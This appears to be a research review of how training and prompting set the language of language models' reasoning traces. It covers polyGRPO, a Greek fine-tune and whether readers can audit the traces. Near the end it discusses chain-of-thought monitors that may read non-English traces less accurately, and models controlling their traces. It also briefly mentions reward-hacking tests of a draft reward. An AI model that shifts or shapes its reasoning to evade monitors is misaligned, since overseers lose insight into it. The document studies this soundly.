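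Those losses occurred with the English reward, so the language of the trace can't be the cause. The language did matter in a few other cases. Training on Bengali lowered the larger Gemma model's accuracy on easy maths with the native reward but raised it with the English one. The same happened to the smaller Gemma model in Swahili. But the larger model had no such loss in Swahili, nor did the smaller one in Bengali. A developer would therefore have to test each combination of model and language on more than the training task.

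### Larger losses in a smaller study

Dobler and colleagues contrast their averages with the drops of up to 10 points that Huang and colleagues found. Huang's group trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on maths problems in English, Chinese or German, then tested it on MATH500 in six languages. They also tried adding a prompt to use the question's language, either alone or together with the ungated language reward.

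| Training questions and control | Accuracy, six languages | Chinese questions: match rate | German questions: match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Chinese | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese, with prompt | 53.7% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| German | 61.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| German, with prompt | 60.5% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| German, with prompt and reward | 52.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

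The prompt lowered the German-trained model's accuracy by less than a point, but only because it did not work for German questions. With the reward added, nearly all the traces matched, and accuracy was 9.4 points below that of the uncontrolled version. For the Chinese-trained model, the prompt alone changed the language, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

In one example, a maths club spends 15 dollars on baking, then sells 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at 2 dollars each and 35 brownies at 1 dollar each. The German-trained model without the language reward reasoned in English, keeping the German word "Kekse" for the biscuits, and correctly found a profit of 78 dollars. The model with the reward reasoned in German, added up the income as 91 dollars instead of 93, and answered 76.

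Huang and colleagues also conclude that non-English questions are better training material than English ones, and suggest that German's grammar may be one reason. But most of the benefit of German training on MATH500 seems to have a simpler explanation, which is that the model switched away from reasoning in German. The match rates show that, on German questions, the model trained in English reasoned in German, while the model trained in German avoided it. The first scored 50.9% and the second 60.7%. On English questions, where both reasoned in English, they scored 62.7% and 62.8%. The switch can't explain everything, because the German-trained model also did better on the English questions of MGSM, with 91.0% against 85.8%.

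The ungated reward may have contributed to the larger drops, since it can favour a wrong answer in the right language. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and tests, and neither reports comparing the two kinds of reward on the same model. The 9.4-point loss is therefore weak evidence that gating protects accuracy.

### polyGRPO

In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (April 2026), Wu, Wei and colleagues treated a change of reasoning language as a way to explore different solutions, whereas the methods so far treat it as something to prevent or direct. Before training, they found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes solved MGSM problems more accurately in another language than in English, and that the best language varied with the language of the question.

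Their method, polyGRPO, changes how GRPO samples its group. The model writes five answers to each question. For four of them, it is told to use a language picked at random from a set of ten, and for the fifth it can use any language. For a Thai question, the group might contain traces in German, Swahili, Chinese and Russian, plus one in the language the model chose. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the right format earns another 1, but there is no reward for following the language instruction. If only the Chinese and German attempts succeed, training makes those attempts more likely.

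Wu and colleagues trained on 18,140 maths examples, made from 1,703 English questions and their translations into nine languages. They compared polyGRPO with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, with instructions to answer in English. The average score on MGSM rose from 67.2% to 73.0% with GRPO and to 75.9% with polyGRPO. On English commonsense questions, which were not in the training data, the original model scored 77.1%, GRPO 75.5% and polyGRPO 82.0%.

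The gains depend on the settings. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated ten answers per question instead of five, its MGSM score fell from 51.0% to 15.2%, and it began to produce garbled text. Letting a 3-billion-parameter model choose the language of every answer worked as well as polyGRPO.

The variety of languages disappeared during training. Before training, when free to choose, the model answered 59% of the Thai training questions in Chinese and 41% in Thai. English accounted for 72% of the answers after the second pass through the data and 99.7% after the third. Park and colleagues found the same drift when they rewarded only correct answers. Wu and colleagues see the early variety as scaffolding for stronger reasoning skills that don't depend on any one language. The finished model is more accurate, but Thai speakers who don't read English can't follow its reasoning.

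### Setting the language after training

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of restoring reasoning in the user's language. One was a very short prefilled opening, such as "D'accord," for French or "Sawa," for Swahili. The other was a new version of polyGRPO in which every training prompt named a language and a reasoning trace in that language earned an extra reward of 1, even if the answer was wrong. The results are averages over the eleven languages of MGSM.

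| Model | Control when answering | Accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Original | prefilled opening | 66.8% | 99.7% |
| GRPO | none | 73.0% | 17.8% |
| GRPO | prefilled opening | 72.4% | 99.7% |
| polyGRPO | none | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| polyGRPO | prefilled opening | 74.3% | 99.1% |
| polyGRPO with language reward | none | 74.4% | 52.3% |
| polyGRPO with language reward | instruction | 66.0% | 99.1% |

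The last match rate may be a copying error, because its figure for each language is identical to the one the paper prints for polyGRPO with the prefilled opening. The accuracy figures are not duplicated.

A prefilled opening moved nearly all of polyGRPO's traces into the user's language and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The version trained with the language reward, when instructed to use the user's language, scored 8.3 points lower than the prefilled model. The difference was largest in Telugu, where the prefilled model solved 38.4% of the problems and the instructed one 12.8%.

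The language reward is probably not the only reason for the low score. On English questions, the rewarded model scored 93.6% without a language instruction and 87.6% with one, although nearly all its reasoning was in English both times. The instruction therefore seems to have lowered accuracy. A fairer test would give the rewarded model a prefilled opening too. Wu and colleagues call their work on the language reward preliminary, and say that its size and how it counts matching text need more careful design.

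Training mostly in English can also improve native reasoning. With prefilled openings, accuracy on French questions rose from 74.8% in the original model to 83.2% after polyGRPO, and accuracy on Swahili questions rose from 16.4% to 34.4%. A developer could therefore let a model reason freely during training and set the language only when a user asks a question.

These are school-level problems, where prefilled openings had already worked well for larger models. Openings reduced accuracy more on AIME in the tests by Qi and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues did not test theirs on harder maths. Dobler and colleagues left stronger control of the reasoning language at inference time for later work, so it is also unknown whether their English-rewarded models would do better on hard problems with a Telugu opening than the models trained to reason in Telugu.

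## August 2026: a Greek fine-tune judged by readability as well as accuracy

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried to make open models reason in Greek and at first judged their work by accuracy. They rebuilt the training data five times without raising the score, then found that chance alone could change it more than any of their revisions had. They then focused on the language and length of the reasoning, which had changed reliably. Both authors work for Kiefer SA, an Athens company that releases the models, so they have an interest in good results, although they also describe six mistakes in their own measurements.

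### Models and training data

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four models: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Nvidia's NemotronH-30B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The models have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use 3.6 to 4.0 billion per token, so they need about the same amount of compute to run.

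The training set has 118,092 examples, mostly in Greek. Of these, 59,107 contain a reasoning trace, and maths makes up 38% of them. The other 58,985 are ordinary requests and replies, meant to preserve the model's ability to answer without reasoning.

Most of the reasoning questions came from public English datasets, in translation. The traces did not. When the authors asked a language model to translate a trace, it returned a tidy summary without the false starts and corrections. They therefore had commercial models solve each question afresh in Greek, and kept a trace only if its answer was correct. To compare the two styles, they scored traces for structure:

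*S* = 0.40*b* + 0.25*v* + 0.25*p* + 0.10*ℓ*

where *b* stands for backtracking, *v* for checking, *p* for the share of flowing prose as opposed to numbered lists, and *ℓ* for length. On one set of commonsense questions, translated human explanations averaged 0.27 and newly generated traces 0.68.

Barua and colleagues had instead found that translated traces gave better results. The Greek study's case for generating traces rests on the structure score, which did not predict accuracy in the study's own test. A model trained on the 15,607 highest-scoring traces reached 69.5% accuracy, and one trained on the same number picked at random reached 69.0%. But even the random traces averaged 0.59 on the structure score, so the test doesn't show whether tidy summaries would have been worse.

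### Six measures and what changed

The study measures six things:

- **Correctness:** the share of right answers.
- **Language:** the share of traces in which at least 90% of the letters are Greek.
- **Length:** words per trace and per correct answer.
- **Termination:** how often the model reaches the token limit without answering.
- **Steps:** the number of intermediate conclusions in a trace.
- **Overrun:** how often a trace is at least three times the usual length on a question that most versions of the model get right.

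Kirouane and Petrocheilos rejected any measure that correlated strongly with trace length. This ruled out a claim that their model repeated itself 29 times less than the original, because the repetition measure mostly detected long traces.

Before fine-tuning, none of the 1,000 traces for Greek questions passed the 90% test. Most mixed English with Greek, which typically made up a third of the letters, so a Greek reader would have recognised only fragments. After fine-tuning, about 98% passed, and the models still reasoned in English for English questions.

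| Model | Greek traces after training | Grammatical Greek, before → after | Median trace in tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.0% | 41 of 58 → 42 of 58 | 1,788 → 586 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% | 32 of 57 → 40 of 58 | 396 → 640 |
| NemotronH-30B | 97.4% | 13 of 58 → 27 of 57 | 681 → 638 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 98.1% | 12 of 58 → 29 of 58 | not reported |

A language model judged the grammar of short pieces of free-form Greek. About half of the Greek from the two Nvidia models still failed after training, so a trace can pass the letter count even if its Greek is poor.

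Qwen's traces became shorter after fine-tuning partly because the model overran less often on easy questions. The original overran on 98% of them, and the fine-tuned versions on 0.2% to 12%.

Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the traces shrank less in tokens than in words. Qwen's traces became 3.7 times shorter in words and 3.0 times shorter in tokens, so each word took about 1.2 times as many tokens as before. The increase was probably this small because the original traces already contained a good deal of Greek.

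*MET* (2026), a project on moral reasoning in several languages, reports a similar result with Qwen3-4B. Forcing the model to reason in the native language with a prefilled opening lowered its average score by 2.17 points. After training, the model used the native language in about 90% of its traces without being forced, up from under 1%, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original.

### How far chance moves the score

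Training involves random choices. In the Greek study, a number called the seed determined the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the examples. The authors trained one version of Qwen three times, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

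The scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe the authors had measured. The reasoning stayed in Greek in all three runs, and its median length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

The three scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 4.4 points. With this much noise, two models trained once each must differ by about 12 points (1.96 × √2 × σ) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original involves only one training run, so the threshold is about 9 points (1.96 × σ).

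Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Other projects have found less noise. In *MLToolBench* (2026), the standard deviation over three reinforcement learning seeds was about 1 point or less for a 35-billion-parameter model. In *SD-Search* (2026), it ranged from 0.6 to 2.8 points over five seeds, depending on the test. If σ is 1, the two thresholds fall to about 3 and 2 points. Even then, a 2-point gain from one reinforcement learning run is weak evidence, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises against reporting such a gain.

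Some of the earlier results hold up better than others:

- OpenThinker3 lost 9 to 12 points in Spanish and French in the ReasonXL experiments, which is more than chance would explain even at the higher noise level.
- SmolLM3's losses of about 3 points in the same languages would be convincing only if the noise was low.
- Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once, but their 2.8-point advantage for English reasoning is an average over 42 pairs of runs. With σ at 4.4 and independent errors, that average has a standard error of about 1 point, so it is much more reliable than any single pair.
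- Prompting experiments compare one fixed model with itself, so training seeds don't affect them.

Randomness in generating the answers also makes scores vary. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from this alone, particularly on small tests such as the 30-question AIME. Qi and colleagues avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable next token.

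One effect in the Greek study did replicate. Six versions of Qwen trained only on the reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, compared with 66.7% for nine that were then also trained on the ordinary requests (*p* = 0.0008). The authors suggest using reasoning examples alone, although gpt-oss did better when trained on both kinds, with only one run of each approach.

### Whether Greek reasoning costs accuracy

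Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that almost nothing happened to accuracy. They base this on the best of 15 versions of Qwen, which scored 76.5% against the original's 77.2%, and picking the best of 15 favours the fine-tune. The released models all score lower than their originals on Greek questions:

| Model | Maths | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.9% → 83.3% | 82.4% → 75.8% | 42.6% → 37.3% |
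| gpt-oss-20b | 90.7% → 78.6% | 63.2% → 53.3% | 32.2% → 26.5% |
| NemotronH-30B | 86.6% → 71.5% | 49.2% → 39.7% | 26.8% → 9.8% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 76.9% → 75.6% | 46.3% → 40.9% | 25.0% → 23.8% |

The average loss across the four models is about 8 points. Chance could explain the loss for one model, but it is unlikely to explain an average loss that large.

Answer format explains a large part of the gap. The prompt required a final line stating the answer, and the released fine-tuned Qwen model left it out on 24% of the Greek questions. Among responses that included the line, it scored 95.8% in maths, compared with 96.0% for the original model, but was still 4.0 points behind in commonsense and 3.2 in logic. These figures may overstate the fine-tuned model's accuracy if it left out the line mostly on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

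Format errors can also favour a fine-tuned model. An early scoring program took the last option mentioned as the answer, so if a model answered B and then explained why C was wrong, the program recorded C. This penalised models that explained themselves at length and gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points on one test.

The way the test problems were translated also distorted the scores. The original Qwen solved 95.6% of the maths problems that people had translated into Greek, but only 90.7% of those that a language model had translated. The fine-tuned versions did slightly better on the machine-translated ones, probably because the same model had written their maths training traces and they had learned its style of Greek. The fine-tuning test by Qi and colleagues may have had the same bias, since GPT-4o-mini translated both their training traces and many of their test questions.

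A different mix of questions in each language can by itself produce the 17.5-point gap that the authors first saw between Greek and English. In an invented example, a model solves 90% of maths questions and 40% of logic questions in either language. If the Greek test is half maths and half logic, the model scores 65%. If the English test is 85% maths and 15% logic, it scores 82.5%, which is 17.5 points higher.

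In the controlled comparison, Greek traces scored 1.4 points higher (0.65 standard errors), with a 95% interval from about −3 to +6 points. Reasoning in Greek therefore probably doesn't make this model much less accurate. But the model had trained heavily on Greek traces, so the result doesn't show how accurate it would have been after equal training in English. Dobler and colleagues made that comparison.

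The number of tokens per word did not cause the 17.5-point gap. But a tight token limit can distort other comparisons, and it doesn't always put Greek at a disadvantage, because a model that reasons mainly in English may write at length. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the original Qwen failed to finish 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8%, compared with 77.2% at 4,096 tokens. At the lower limit, the fine-tuned model would have appeared far more accurate than the original because its Greek traces were short.

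### Asking for another language

The first fine-tuned version of Qwen reasoned in Greek too rigidly. When the authors gave it 1,000 Greek questions and told it to think in English, it never did. They retrained it on matched pairs, with each Greek question and trace alongside the English original. The new version reasoned in the language of the question by default, and when told to think in English about a Greek question, it did so 44.8% of the time. The gpt-oss version did so 62.5% of the time and the two Nvidia versions never did, although all four had the same training data and recipe. When told to think in Greek about an English question, the four models did so 84% to 93% of the time.

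The authors then trained copies of the Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt. They fixed the rewards and the criteria for success in advance. They also tried to cheat the reward with 28 kinds of bad response, and found that a draft of the reward gave full marks to fluent Greek containing no calculation. They gave one copy random rewards to show how much would change without a useful signal.

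| Reward | Greek traces | Accuracy | Final line missing | Obeys "think in English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 98.0% | 73.7% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.1% | 74.0% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
| Correct, well-formatted, finished answers | 98.2% | 77.2% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| The same, plus the question's language | 98.0% | 77.2% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus obeying language requests | 98.3% | 77.0% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

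Rewarding obedience raised compliance by 9.1 points, less than the 15 points the authors had required to call the behaviour trainable. The copy with no language reward gained 4.0 points, so the obedience reward may account for only about 5 of those 9.1 points.

That copy also kept reasoning in Greek, at a rate of 98.2%, whereas Park and colleagues had seen a model stop reasoning in Ukrainian under a similar reward. The copy probably stayed in Greek because Greek and English traces differed little in accuracy, so rewarding correct answers did little to favor English. The training was short and covered only one model, so longer training or harder problems might still cause a switch.

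### Whether people can check the traces

The model card for the gpt-oss version, KIEFERSA's *Sophea OSS v1*, recommends it for uses where someone reads the trace. No one has tested how well Greek readers can follow the trace. The hand-labelling covered only the language of each sentence, not how easy the reasoning was to follow, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos call the idea that users can audit the reasoning a hypothesis.

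Studies with English readers offer some evidence that traces help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in GPT-5's solutions and showed them to 50 people in six formats. Readers located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step traces and 57.1% in traces that began with a plan, although slightly more of them preferred the planned format. These traces had about four steps. Real traces are much longer, and participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long traces were repetitive and hard to follow. Greek readers may therefore benefit from the shorter length of Qwen's traces as well as from the change of language.

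Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave people difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
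| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, traces made people more likely to accept right answers but made no difference to how often they accepted wrong ones, so the traces did not help them catch mistakes. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and missing steps were the hardest errors for them to notice.

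There is much less evidence from other languages. In *mR3* (2025), 20 native speakers of 12 languages rated traces for logic and factual accuracy, and several preferred traces in their own language to English ones. Preference is not enough, because Lim and colleagues found that the format people liked best was among the worst for finding errors. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual people judged AI answers in English and in their other language, but the questions were trivia and the answers had no reasoning traces.

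Results from English traces may not apply to Greek, because a model's reasoning can differ between the two languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared traces in 21 language pairs and found that the steps and their order could differ even when the answer was the same. *Beg to Differ* (2025) found that traces in non-Latin scripts contradicted their answers about twice as often as traces in Latin scripts. A Greek reader might therefore have more errors to catch than an English one.

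Translating the English trace for the user would be cheaper than fine-tuning, but the Greek study did not test it. It also has risks. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who couldn't read the original text relied too much on flawed translations because they had no way to judge them.

Developers also use monitors, usually other language models, to read traces and flag misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a trace a legibility score of zero if it leaves the language of the prompt. The original Qwen would fail that test on Greek questions, and the fine-tuned one would usually pass. But a monitor may read English better than Greek, in which case training the model to reason in Greek would help the user but make the monitor less accurate. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a monitor's accuracy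 on traces in different languages. A trace may also be weaker evidence of a model's reasoning if the model can control what it writes there, which is why *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* treats such control as undesirable.

No published experiment appears to test whether people catch more errors when the trace is in their own language. A suitable one would show Greek speakers with limited English the same right and wrong answers with no trace, an English trace, a machine translation of that trace into Greek, or a trace originally written in Greek. It would need nearly 400 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 44% in the share accepted. The study by Palod and colleagues had about 100 per group.
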